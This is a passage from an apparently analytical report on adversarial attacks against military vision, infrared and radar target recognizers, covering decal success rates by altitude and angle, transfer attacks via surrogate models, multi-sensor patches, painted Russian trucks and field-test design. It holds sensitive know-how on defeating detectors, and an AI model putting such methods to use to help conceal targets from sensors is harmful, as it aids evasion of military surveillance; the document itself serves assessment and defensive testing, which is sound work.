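The thirteenth condition has no rate, because CLIPSeg never located a vehicle well enough with the prompt "a vehicle seen from above".

The version with idealized colours reached the highest net rate on a detector, 2.6 points, while the printable version reached only 1.8. With printer colours, the control accounts for about 40% of the raw rate on Faster R-CNN and 90% on FCOS.

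The high rate on DeepLabv3 should be discounted somewhat because that model found only 678 of the 2,534 vehicle views even without an attack. Any printed design easily defeated CLIPSeg. Across repeated runs, the printer's colours made the decal about 12 points weaker against CLIPSeg and one to two points weaker against FCOS and YOLOv8n, but stronger against three of the other segmentation models. An assessor therefore can't assume that printing weakens a patch equally against every model.

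An attack counted as successful against a segmentation model can still leave much of the vehicle labelled. On SegFormer-B0, most of the vehicle pixels the model lost were under the decal itself. An analyst might notice the remaining fragments, although an automatic count could miss the vehicle.

### How success changed with height and angle

Shrestha's group broke down the printable decal's results by viewing geometry for SegFormer-B0, whose internals the attacker knew. The altitude results use only views from nearly overhead. The pixel widths below follow from the camera's focal length.

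| Altitude | Approximate pixels across the decal | Views | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 | 68 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 | 55 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 | 55 | 3.6% |

| Nadir angle | Views | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 357 | 28.9% |
| 10–20° | 217 | 22.6% |
| 20–30° | 192 | 17.2% |
| 30–40° | 394 | 7.4% |
| 40–50° | 328 | 4.0% |
| 50–60° | 228 | 0.9% |
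| 60–70° | 80 | 0.0% |

Success dropped from 69.1% to 3.6% as the decal's width in the image shrank by more than half. The ordinary printed design's success rate stayed near zero at every height, so the model performing poorly on nearby vehicles can't alone explain the high rate at close range. At a ground sample distance of 0.30 m, the decal would be only 7 pixels wide, far narrower than any width tested.

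The exact rates are uncertain because each altitude band contains 55 to 68 views, all of the same three vehicles. The group also gives no breakdown by altitude for a plain grey square, which did better overall than the printed design, so simply covering the roof may account for part of the effect at close range.

The angle results reflect both the camera's distance and the decal's design. The simulated camera stayed within the same range of heights, so it was farther from the vehicle in slanted views. The group had optimized the decal only for views within 8 degrees of vertical, and one designed for slanted views might do better at 60 degrees. Even for this decal, zero successes in 80 views is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7%, or higher if views of the same vehicle tend to succeed or fail together.

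Lighting mattered less than geometry. Success rates were 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. The renders contained no motion blur or bad weather.

None of this provides a correction for detectors. All four detectors stayed between 0% and 11% at every angle, with no clear trend. RetinaNet missed 3.2% of the decal-bearing vehicles at about 15 degrees and 5.5% at about 65 degrees, but it also missed 2.6% and 5.4% of the controls. The decals' effect was too small to show how it changed with angle.

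### A physical test that found no effect

Shrestha's group also printed the decal at a small scale and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, indoors and on a driveway. The method relies on the formula for projected size,

pixels = *fL* ÷ *d*,

where *L* is the object's length. Shrinking both *L* and *d* by the same factor leaves the image size unchanged, so a nearby model can cover as many pixels as a distant truck. But the method doesn't reproduce haze, aircraft movement or the surface of a full-size vehicle.

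The group took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In 21 of them, the equivalent altitude was within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal and in all 21 with it. Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. The 95% upper bound for zero successes in *n* independent trials is

*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which gives 13.3% for *n* = 21. The group's simulated near-vertical rate was 12.1%, so the test can't rule out that the printed decal works as well as the simulated one. If the true rate were 12.1%, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing no successes.

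The upper bound is probably too low, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses under different lighting. If only the poses are independent, *n* is 7 and the bound rises to 35%.

The comparison with 12.1% is also questionable because the group doesn't name the model behind that figure. RetinaNet's overall rate in simulation was 5.1%, and at that rate a test of 21 independent pairs would yield no successes about a third of the time. The null result is therefore weak evidence that simulation overstates the attack's effectiveness.

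One success came from a pair that the group excluded because its equivalent altitude was below the simulated range. The vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. This fits the trend toward greater success at close range, but only two pairs from outside the simulated altitudes were usable.

### Military vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 m

Of the attack studies described here, the one with the longest ranges is from TNO, a Dutch research organization. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) uses recordings of seven military vehicle types, a pickup and an SUV from a US Army database. The recordings extend to 5,000 m, but the study uses only those from 1,000 to 4,500 m.

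The database contains visible-light video taken by day and mid-wave infrared video taken by day and night. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) gives the image size as 640 × 480 pixels. The vehicles drove in circles in front of a slightly elevated camera, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). The images therefore show every side of the vehicles, but from a nearly horizontal angle rather than from overhead.

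The attack was entirely digital. The group used full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, to compute one faint pattern, then added it to the whole of every frame, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. To use it, an adversary would have to break into the camera or its video stream.

Because the pattern covers the frame and not the vehicle, it has the same number of pixels at every range. A printed patch covers fewer pixels as range increases, so the study can't show how far away one would work.

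In the main test of range, the group optimized the pattern on daytime infrared images of vehicles at 1,500 m and applied it at seven other distances. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1.

| Range | Without the attack | With the attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
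| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The abstract gives a median reduction above 95%, but the median of these seven results is 90%. Random noise of the same strength reduced the average score by less than 1%, and a shuffled version of the pattern reduced it by 16%, so the optimized arrangement mattered.

A pattern trained on images taken at 1,500 m worked at all the other ranges tested, and its effect did not decline steadily with distance from 1,500 m. Part of the reason may be that the group randomly resized its training images to between 75% and 150%, which made a vehicle at 1,500 m look as small as one at 2,000 m or as large as one at 1,000 m. The results from 2,500 m onward are therefore the ones that test unfamiliar sizes. The group tried only one training range, so the study doesn't show whether another would have worked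 better.

The 100% reduction at 4,500 m is the least impressive result in the table because the detector was already close to failure at that range. The attack removed only 0.10 from its score there, compared with 0.77 at 1,000 m. An assessor looking only at the percentages could conclude that the attack gets stronger with distance.

Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, found an even sharper drop without any attack. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on infrared images from the same database at 1,000 to 2,500 m. It scored 0.994 on other images from those ranges and 0.263 at 3,000 m, where the vehicles appeared smaller and the range was new to the detector. Their modified detector scored somewhat higher at 3,000 m (0.377), but its score varied by vehicle, with 0.622 for a T-72 tank and 0.163 for a pickup. An attack result at long range is hard to interpret without the unattacked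 result for the same vehicle.

Range in metres is also a poor measure of difficulty for other sensors. Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019), in *A comparison of target detection algorithms using DSIAC ATR algorithm development data*, graded images from this database by the number of pixels on the target and its contrast with its surroundings, both of which can be compared across cameras with different lenses. Viewing angle matters too, because a vehicle 7 m long and 3.5 m wide spans twice as many pixels horizontally from the side as from the front.

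### Range and angle for radar

Synthetic aperture radar can keep the same resolution at very different distances. Its resolution along the flight path is

δ = λ*d* ÷ 2*L*,

where *L* is the length of the flight path used for one image. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a resolution of 0.3 m requires a path of 250 m at a range of 5 km and 2.5 km at a range of 50 km. Resolution in the other direction, along the line of sight, depends on the bandwidth of the radar's pulses and not on distance.

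A more distant target returns a weaker signal. At a fixed resolution and transmitted power, the image's signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly with the cube of the distance. Faint details of the vehicle could disappear into the noise while a strong reflector stays visible, so an added reflector might stand out more.

Steep views reduce a radar's ground detail but give a camera its best view of a roof. A radar that resolves 0.3 m along its line of sight resolves 0.31 m on flat ground at 75 degrees from vertical, but only 0.60 m at 30 degrees. Aspect angle also matters, as SAIPAS showed with simulated reflectors when the attacker didn't know the radar's direction.

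### Why one discount factor won't do

The results don't follow a common pattern with distance, so published rates can't all be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount for each doubling of distance. The simulated decal lost most of its effect between 25 m and 50 m. The TNO pattern still worked at 4,000 m because it didn't shrink. The thermal sheet with a Fourier outline did better at 35 to 45 m than at 15 to 25 m, probably because the detector was less confident about distant people. For a radar reflector, a change of direction could matter more than a tenfold change in distance.

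The outdoor patch trials at 40 m and 60 m don't provide a scaling factor for height either, because the scene and the cars also changed. An assessor has to compare the specific test with the sensor in question. In the invented example below, a drone camera is 300 m from a truck.

| | Published simulation | Invented sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | 19–30 m | 300 m |
| Focal length | 711 pixels | 2,000 pixels |
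| Nadir angle | Near 0° | 45° |
| Size of a 2 m roof decal in the image | 47 × 47 to 75 × 75 pixels | 13 × 9 pixels |
| Success rate on SegFormer-B0 | 69.1% | Not tested |

The invented sensor has a much longer lens, but the decal is still far smaller in its image. The nearest published result by pixel count is 3.6%, for a decal 23 to 28 pixels wide seen from overhead, so this decal would probably fail against SegFormer-B0 on the invented sensor. The success rate of a coarser pattern designed for 13 × 9 pixels would have to be measured separately.

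## What changes when the attacker does not know the model or the sensor

Most of the success rates in earlier sections come from white-box tests, but an adversary in the field would usually have to use a surrogate model. In published tests, attacks built on a surrogate lose anywhere from a little to almost all of their success against the victim model, depending largely on how much the two models have in common. An adversary can also use tactics that require no knowledge of any model, such as the bold stripes seen on Russian military trucks in photographs from 2026, but nobody has published a measurement of the stripes' effect.

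### Why an attack can work on another model

Two networks that learn the same task from similar images tend to rely on similar features. A change that hides those features from one network may therefore hide them from the other. For small changes, the gradient gives a more exact explanation. Let *g*ₛ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and *g*ᵥ the gradient of the victim's loss. If the attacker makes a change of size ε in the direction of *g*ₛ, the victim's loss rises by approximately

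Δ*L* ≈ ε‖*g*ᵥ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

An attack can work even if the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's is small. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a random change typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any given gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would therefore raise the victim's loss about six times as much as noise of the same strength. The attacker can also partly make up for poor alignment by making the change stronger, and someone painting a truck doesn't need to keep it faint.

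### What weakens the transfer

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report on the risk to US military systems, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimated how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and it classified 73% of images correctly. They then attacked it with FGSM, the one-step pixel attack, using the information an attacker would have at each level of knowledge.

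| What the attacker had | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret from the attacker preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Blurring the attacker's training images, to imitate a different camera, preserved another two. But Zhang's group suspects that CIFAR-10 images are so alike that the attacker's network ended up very similar to the victim's. If so, the test understates the value of secrecy. The attack also changed every pixel, which a physical object can't do.

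Preprocessing can disrupt an attack even when the attacker has the right model, as the median filter did with most pixel attacks on radar images. Zhang and colleagues tried an extreme version, shuffling the pixels of every image in a way an attacker would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, but the network's own accuracy fell by 20%, because such networks depend on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A milder proposal is to run detectors at several image scales, since a patch rarely works at all of them. The team did not report testing this, and each extra detector could add false alarms.

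Replacing the model also weakens an attack, but the replacement has to be good. Zhang's group divided the training data into three parts and trained a separate model on each, so that an operator could switch models if an adversary stole one. Under a black-box attack, these models were right 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data, so splitting the data makes sense only if theft is likely.

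### A radar attack prepared from simulated images

Black-box tests on radar usually let the attacker train a surrogate model on the victim's own training images, which a real adversary would seldom have. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who has only simulated radar images. The same group developed SMGAA, the attack that adds simulated scatterers.

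They used the public SAMPLE dataset, which contains 1,345 measured images of ten military vehicle types, each paired with a simulated image. The attacker had no access to the victim model or to any measured image, but did have considerable knowledge of other kinds:

- The attacker knew the shape and radar properties of the vehicles and their surroundings. This is reasonable for someone hiding their own vehicles.
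- The attacker knew the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing geometry. The group suggests that an adversary could get these from intelligence, received signals or a satellite's orbit.
- The attacker knew which ten vehicle types the victim could name.
- For each measured image, the attacker prepared the change on its simulated twin, and so in effect knew the radar's direction for that image.

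The pixel attacks also assume that the attacker can alter the radar's image directly. With changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255, six attack methods succeeded 47% to 80% of the time, averaged over eleven victim networks, when the attacker's surrogate network had learned from measured images, and 25% to 43% when it had learned from simulated ones. Random noise of the same strength succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. Without an attack, the victim networks were almost perfect, but they had been trained on the same measured images used for testing.

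Whether secret training data or an unfamiliar architecture protects better depends on the network. With PGD, the repeated version of FGSM, attacks built on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on the victims' data succeeded 51.87% of the time against ten other architectures. Attacks built on a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on simulated images succeeded only 19.93% of the time against a ResNet-18 victim, so secret data gave more protection. The order was reversed for ConvNeXt, a newer design. Attacks built on a ConvNeXt surrogate trained on the victims' data succeeded 53.35% of the time against other architectures, while those built on one trained on simulated images succeeded 81.56% of the time against a ConvNeXt victim.

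#### Improving the surrogate

Peng and colleagues then developed a method called the transferability estimation attack (TEA), which changes the surrogate so that its gradient is more likely to match that of an unseen victim. It uses noisy copies of the simulated images in place of the missing measured ones. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate until its gradient points in a similar direction for each image and its noisy copy. A search then adjusts two settings, how sharply the network's units switch on and how much each block of layers adds to its input, to maximize

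*L*total = ½(*L*data + *L*model).

*L*data is the cosine between the gradients for the clean and noisy images. *L*model is the cosine between the surrogate's gradients before and after the adjustment, and it keeps the surrogate close to what it learned about the vehicles.

TEA raised the average success of PGD from 24.97% to 47.36% with ResNet-18, from 17.63% to 46.10% with ResNet-34, and from 39.02% to 52.72% with ConvNeXt. Those rates are close to those of ordinary surrogates trained on measured data, but the comparison somewhat favors simulated data because the group didn't apply TEA to the measured-data surrogates, which might have improved as well.

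A surrogate that recognizes vehicles more accurately doesn't necessarily produce better attacks, so an adversary with a mediocre recognizer could still be a capable attacker. Training ResNet-18 with added noise raised its accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91%, but lowered the success rate of attacks prepared with it from 25% to 18%. In the same comparison, the TEA version was only 47% accurate, but its attacks succeeded 45% of the time.

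#### Three added scatterers

The test closest to a physical attack used SMGAA to optimize three scatterers on each simulated image, then inserted them into the matching measured image. It covered 100 images.

| Victim | Success, ordinary surrogate | Success, TEA surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 31% | 40% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 28% | 35% |
| ResNet-18 | 21% | 28% |
| VGG-16 | 25% | 38% |
| Average | 26.25% | 35.25% |

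Peng and colleagues describe this as a test on three victims, but their results list four and average over all four. Each rate has a standard error of four or five points, so no single row is convincing. The gain is probably real, though, because all four victims were affected. They report no result for randomly placed scatterers, so readers can't calculate a net success rate.

The 26.25% is close to the 25.7% average for transfer in the original SMGAA tests, where surrogate and victim both learned from measured images. In those tests, the figure was 87.2% when the attacker knew the model. The datasets and networks differ, but the similar transfer results hint that when an attacker doesn't know the model, also lacking measured data weakens a scatterer attack only slightly. An attacker who also didn't know the radar's direction would probably do worse than 35.25%. The group lists mismatched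 viewing angles and vehicle types as future work, and it did not build a reflector.

### Deceiving a visible and an infrared camera together

A second sensor makes an attack harder because the attacker has to disguise the same object in both images. A sheet that breaks up a vehicle's heat pattern, for example, may be obvious in visible light.

How much a second sensor helps the defender depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an object makes a visible-light detector miss a share *p* of vehicles and an infrared detector miss a share *q*. If the system reports a vehicle when either detector finds it, the attack succeeds only when both miss, so its success rate is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but then one miss is enough, and the attack succeeds at least as often as it would against either detector alone.

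In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) designed a patch made of areas with different colours and emissivities. On paired images from the DroneVehicle dataset, it succeeded 64.1% to 81.7% of the time against five detectors, compared with 1.9% to 11.2% for random patches. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, it succeeded 53.5% to 59.0% of the time, compared with at most 1.4% for random patches.

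For the YOLOv5 detector, the group also reports separate rates of 64.2% in visible light and 76.8% in infrared. If both figures refer to the same vehicles, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor would miss between 41% and 64% of them, and one that requires detections from both would miss at least 77%.

The patches also worked against detectors they had not been optimized for, but less often. Averaged over the five detectors, success on DroneVehicle was about 74% when the patch was optimized for the detector under attack and 54% when it was optimized for another. Transferred patches were least effective against YOLOv11, the newest detector, where success fell from 74% to between 36% and 41%. However, all five detectors had been fine-tuned for the same task, so an attacker facing a detector trained on secret images might do worse.

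The infrared part of the simulation is questionable because it includes the radiation a surface emits but leaves out what it reflects. Huang and colleagues argue that the contrast between two materials survives changes in temperature, since emitted radiation is proportional to emissivity. With reflection included, the contrast between two surfaces at temperature *T*, in surroundings at *T*ᵣ, is

Δ*M* = (ε₁ − ε₂)σ(*T*⁴ − *T*ᵣ⁴).

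The paper gives emissivities of 0.90 and 0.15 for two of its materials. With surfaces at 30 °C and surroundings at 10 °C, the contrast between them is about 86 watts per square metre when reflected radiation is included, compared with 359 from the emission-only formula. The contrast disappears when the surroundings are as warm as the patch. The patch could therefore be much weaker outdoors than in the simulation, particularly on a vertical surface that reflects warm ground or buildings.

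#### A visible patch and a shifted heat image

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) attacks detectors that merge visible and infrared images inside one network. Its patch imitates natural surface textures such as rust or dried mud, and software predicts how the patch's colours would appear in infrared. The attack also shifts the vehicle slightly in the infrared image, so that its heat no longer lines up with its visible outline.

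A patch can't cause the shift between the cameras' images. The team says the shift represents mismatches between cameras with different exposure times or frame rates when the scene is moving. Such mismatches occur, but an adversary doesn't control them. In tests against a detector called COMO, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44.2% of the time without the shift and 60.2% with it, and a further change to the optimization raised the rate to 64.2%. The 44.2% is the better estimate of what the patch contributes, though it also comes from edited images.

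The same tests give a rough idea of how much the second sensor protects. Without any of the method's added components, the success rate was 32.3%. Giving the patch a matching infrared appearance raised it to 53.1%, and then making the patch look natural lowered it by nine points. These attacks transferred unusually well, at 59% to 91%, presumably because misaligned images confuse any network that merges them. We can therefore infer little from these rates about how well a printed patch would transfer.

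Physical evidence has to come from earlier work that both papers cite, including a 2023 patch for both bands by Wei's group, whose infrared studies appear above. When Huang's group reran that patch, it succeeded 31% to 47% of the time on DroneVehicle images and 15% to 21% in the simulated scenes. These figures don't replace the original physical tests, whose distances and controls need checking before anyone applies their results to a sensor on an aircraft.

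### RAND's assessment of operational feasibility

Zhang and colleagues considered a side that wants to hide a valuable asset from an opponent using visible-light cameras, radar and intercepted communications. They excluded attacks on the stored data, reasoning that someone who had broken into the network could do worse things. They also excluded decoys.

| Case | Knowledge and access the attacker needs | Result |
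|---|---|---|
| Printed patches and a jeep | The detector's internals, and access to the jeep or its route | Detection close to zero in digital tests; outdoors, some disruption from about 100 feet but little from higher up |
| Simulated reflectors on vehicles in radar scenes | The radar's band and access to the vehicles, but not the model for simple placement | Mean average precision down from 57% to 32%, and back to 56% after retraining |
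| Altered voice recordings | The internals of a speech-transcription model, and control of the audio before transmission | Speaker identification down from 82% to 70%; crude distortion lowered it to as little as 32% |

The jeep trial appears to be the desert trial described earlier, but the two accounts differ. Hartnett's paper reports that no printed patch worked in any frame, whereas the RAND report shows frames from about 100 feet in which the detector drew two boxes on the jeep instead of one. Two boxes could count as a miss under a strict overlap rule, but an analyst would still have noticed the jeep.

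The team concluded from the trial that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to defeat a distant surveillance aircraft. They also calculated that a detector fooled in 99% of frames would still find a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. In practice, the gaps between detections could be much longer, because errors in successive frames are not independent.

Unlike most radar studies, the radar case tests detection in whole scenes. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, but one in the centre of each vehicle substantially reduced detection, even though its position wasn't optimized. Retraining the detector on reflectors in the same central position reversed almost all of that loss, but doesn't show how the detector would cope if an adversary moved them. The team adds that bright reflections attract attention and might prompt the opponent to send a camera.

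Overall, they conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic papers imply. An adversary needs a lot of information to prepare one, and ordinary deception is often cheaper and works on people too. They recommend protecting model parameters and training data, combining sensors and retraining quickly. They warn that an attack that hides something gives no sign that it has happened.

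Combining sensors requires care even without an adversary. Zhang's group discusses the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her previous path. A patch that made a detector switch between labels could cause similar trouble in a badly designed system.

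Several of the RAND report's assumptions look weaker than they did in 2022. The 2024 radar study found that an attacker does not need measured images, and SAIPAS extended simulated reflector attacks to unknown directions. Sensors have changed too. RAND assumed a surveillance aircraft far from its target, but an attack drone flies toward the vehicle, so a painted pattern fills more and more of its image. This weakens the objection that patches are too small, although the pattern must also work at many scales. The studies since 2022 don't include a convincing physical trial against a distant overhead sensor, so RAND's scepticism about that case holds up well.

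### Striped trucks and tires on aircraft

In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported on photographs of Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes. The photographs had appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. More recent photographs showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes. *The Economist* also reported, in an article that Infobae republished in Spanish in July, that some Russian drones now have similar markings.

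The photographs show that the paint exists, but its purpose is inferred, since the coverage cites no Russian explanation. Experts disagree about whether it works. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training images would "certainly have an effect" on its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said the paint puts trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the model learned from.

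Ukrainian commentators are more doubtful. *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, cites experts who see almost no point in the paint. They say naval "dazzle" camouflage in the First World War was meant to defeat optical rangefinders, while machine vision works on different principles. That is a fair objection to the historical comparison, but it doesn't answer Humphreys, whose argument is about training images. *Тактика от 100 години*, from the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, quotes the Ukrainian publication Defence Express as saying that a drone operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. That is most likely at night, because in sunlight black paint gets warmer than white.

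No one has published figures on how often any drone's recognizer misses a striped truck, or on whether striped trucks survive longer than plain ones. Survival rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because crews might paint the trucks that travel the most dangerous roads. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting too, but he gave no details and had an interest in sounding confident.

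#### Tires on parked aircraft

The evidence on tires is slightly better. Photographs from 2023 showed Russian aircraft with tires laid on their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing such a plane, according to RFE/RL. Moore was well placed to know, but gave no success rate and named no model. Tires also cover part of the wing and break up its outline, so even a measured effect would have to be compared with that of another covering of the same size to show whether the arrangement of the tires mattered.

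#### Why unfamiliar paint needs no access to the model

An adversarial pattern exploits the gradient of a particular model, whereas unfamiliar paint only has to make a vehicle look unlike the training images, and the attacker can often guess what those images show. According to De Cubber, dark green paint and the "Z" symbol would be obvious cues for a detector of Russian vehicles. Covering them could affect any model that relies on them, whatever its architecture.

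The closest evidence on this tactic comes from the random patterns that researchers use as controls. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random roof pattern caused most of the fall in mean average precision, while in simulations by Yeghiazaryan's group, random blocks over a whole car hid at most a fifth of vehicles. Neither pattern resembles broad stripes on a truck, so the results suggest only that the effect could be anywhere from small to substantial.

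Retraining could remove the advantage. Humphreys expects that a classifier would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start again. Developers might retrain sooner by adding stripes to existing photographs, although a recognizer trained on artificial stripes may not do as well on real ones. They also learn of the attack early, because a striped truck is conspicuous and photographs of it circulate online. A subtler attack could go unnoticed for months.

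Retraining should be limited, because a model that learned to ignore colour and markings might find more striped army trucks but could also flag more civilian ones. De Cubber points out that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't start reporting school buses. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads where these attacks take place.

Bold paint may also make a truck easier for people to see. Brave1's spokesman says a human always authorizes a strike, and Infobae reports that human operators still control most combat drones. The stripes probably help an operator who is already watching the road, but an operator who looks only at objects the software has flagged may never notice a truck it misses. The paint could also matter after the operator has chosen a target, when the drone has to follow it without help. RFE/RL says the US-made Hornet drone reportedly works this way, but the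 coverage doesn't describe how its software responds to striped vehicles.

### How far secrecy protects a fielded system

The case for secrecy is strongest when the adversary has to guess several things at once. The scatterer attack lost more than two thirds of its success on unfamiliar models. Outdoors, the mismatched patterns on the Peugeot and the desert jeep did much less than in digital tests. Updates add to this protection, since an adversary who has tested an attack on one version can't be sure it will work on the next. Results also vary greatly between models, so an adversary who can't test on the real one wouldn't know what to expect. Shrestha's group tested the printable decal under 13 victim conditions, and its success ranged from 1.7% to 76.8% in those with a rate to report.

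Secrecy may protect a model less than its owners think, because an adversary may be able to build a similar one. Radar researchers rely heavily on MSTAR, and many developers fine-tune a public detector on their own images, so an adversary can download the same detector. RAND's black-box attack did nearly as much damage as its white-box attack, probably because the two networks were trained on such similar images. Simulated training data could have a similar effect in radar. Sandia's onboard identifier was trained on simulated images, so an adversary who simulated the same vehicles might be able to imitate it more closely than an identifier trained on secret measurements.

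A model on a drone is also harder to keep secret than one on a guarded server, because the enemy may recover its software from a crash. If that happens, the white-box results become relevant until the owner replaces the model.

Both arguments have support, but the evidence for shared weaknesses comes mainly from digital tests, and the few outdoor trials with mismatched models found weak effects or none. None of the studies described here measured how well an attack transfers between two detectors fine-tuned from the same public model on different secret images, which may be the most common situation in practice. Until someone measures this, an assessor can at least ask the supplier which public models and datasets the recognizer was built from, and how long an update takes to reach the sensors in use.

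## Designing a field test of an attack claim

Published success rates depend so heavily on the model and the viewing conditions that an organization using a sensor often has to test an attack claim itself. A drone can record thousands of frames in an afternoon, but they may amount to only a few dozen independent trials. A test that finds no effect may therefore have had too few independent trials to detect one.

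### Decisions to make before filming

Testers should first state the claim in a form the test could disprove. An invented example is "A printed sheet 2 m square on the roof makes this drone's detector miss a truck at 100 to 400 m." They should also state what the attacker knew about the model, the sensor and the site, because a failed black-box attack is only weak evidence that an adversary who has captured a drone would fail too.

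Testers also need to name the exact version of the model. Developers often compress a network so that it fits on a drone's computer, and the compressed version may respond differently. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to consider this effect.

Next, the testers fix the main measure and the confidence threshold. For the truck, they might count a pass as a miss if the detector never reports the truck in three successive frames at the operators' usual threshold. They should set the threshold before seeing the scores, because that choice alone can decide the result, as it did in the infrared tests. Saving every score lets others recalculate the result at other thresholds.

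The testers should then test the truck in at least three states: bare, covered with a plain sheet of the same size and material, and covered with the optimized pattern. An ordinary camouflage print makes a useful fourth, because Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is most interesting if it outperforms cheap alternatives such as print-outs of other objects or textures. The testers should also photograph the pattern under the conditions its designer intended. If it fails there, the print is probably faulty, and a failure from the air would be weak evidence against the attack.

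Changing sheets between passes is slow, so a crew may want to film all the bare passes first. The light would then change along with the covering. Testers can avoid this by running the conditions in random order within each hour.

Test conditions can also differ in ways that experimenters don't notice. Shrestha and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their study compared two patches that were meant to differ only in their inks, but the patches also differed in task, optimization budget and batch size. Different runs had also been scored on different subsets of the images. They replaced the comparison with one in which 17 recorded settings matched, and rescored the main results on the full set of images.

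### The test matrix

A test matrix has one cell for each combination of conditions to test. With three distances, three angles, three times of day and two trucks, the hypothetical test has 54 cells. Testing three coverings with five passes each per cell requires 810 passes, or 81 hours of flying at six minutes per pass.

Testers can cut this to a third by flying nine of the 27 combinations of distance, angle and time:

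| Distance to truck | Straight down | 30° from vertical | 60° from vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Morning | Midday | Dusk |
| 200 m | Midday | Dusk | Morning |
| 400 m | Dusk | Morning | Midday |

Each distance occurs once with each angle and each time of day, and each angle occurs once with each time. The plan now needs 270 passes, 90 for each covering. But if the pattern works only at dusk from 400 m, the effect would appear in only one of the tested combinations, so the testers couldn't tell whether the vertical view was also necessary.

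Simulation can help testers choose which cells to fly. Shrestha's group placed its virtual camera at nine heights, twelve angles from vertical and eight compass directions, which gives 864 nominal positions around each vehicle. That is too many for any flight program, but testers could simulate such a grid first and then fly the cells where the attack did best, along with some where it failed.

The report should include every planned cell, even those that bad weather spoiled. For each, it should give the number of passes, the misses with each covering, and the width of the pattern in pixels. If the detector also misses the bare truck, the cell has no success rate.

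A test should also keep each vehicle's results separate. Shrestha's group found that a plain grey square on the roof of a box truck usually improved the segmentation model's outline of the vehicle, apparently because the model struggled with the truck's featureless body. Averaging that truck's results with those of other vehicles could hide a real effect on the others.

Five passes are too few to judge a single cell. If the pattern fails on all five, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 45%. The cells are useful mainly for showing trends across the matrix.

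### Why 2,000 frames may count as 40

Successive video frames are very similar, so a miss in one usually means a miss in the next, and each new frame adds little information.

Statisticians describe this with the within-pass correlation ρ. It is 0 when frames from the same pass are no more alike than frames from different passes, and 1 when every frame in a pass has the same outcome. For *N* frames in passes of *m* frames each, the effective sample size is approximately

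*n*eff = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Take 2,000 frames from 20 passes, so that *m* is 100, with a correlation of 0.5:

*n*eff = 2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 2,000 ÷ 50.5 ≈ 40.

If the attack never succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%. Treating the frames as independent would give 0.15%, which is almost 50 times too low.

| Within-pass correlation | Effective sample | Upper bound after no successes |
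|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

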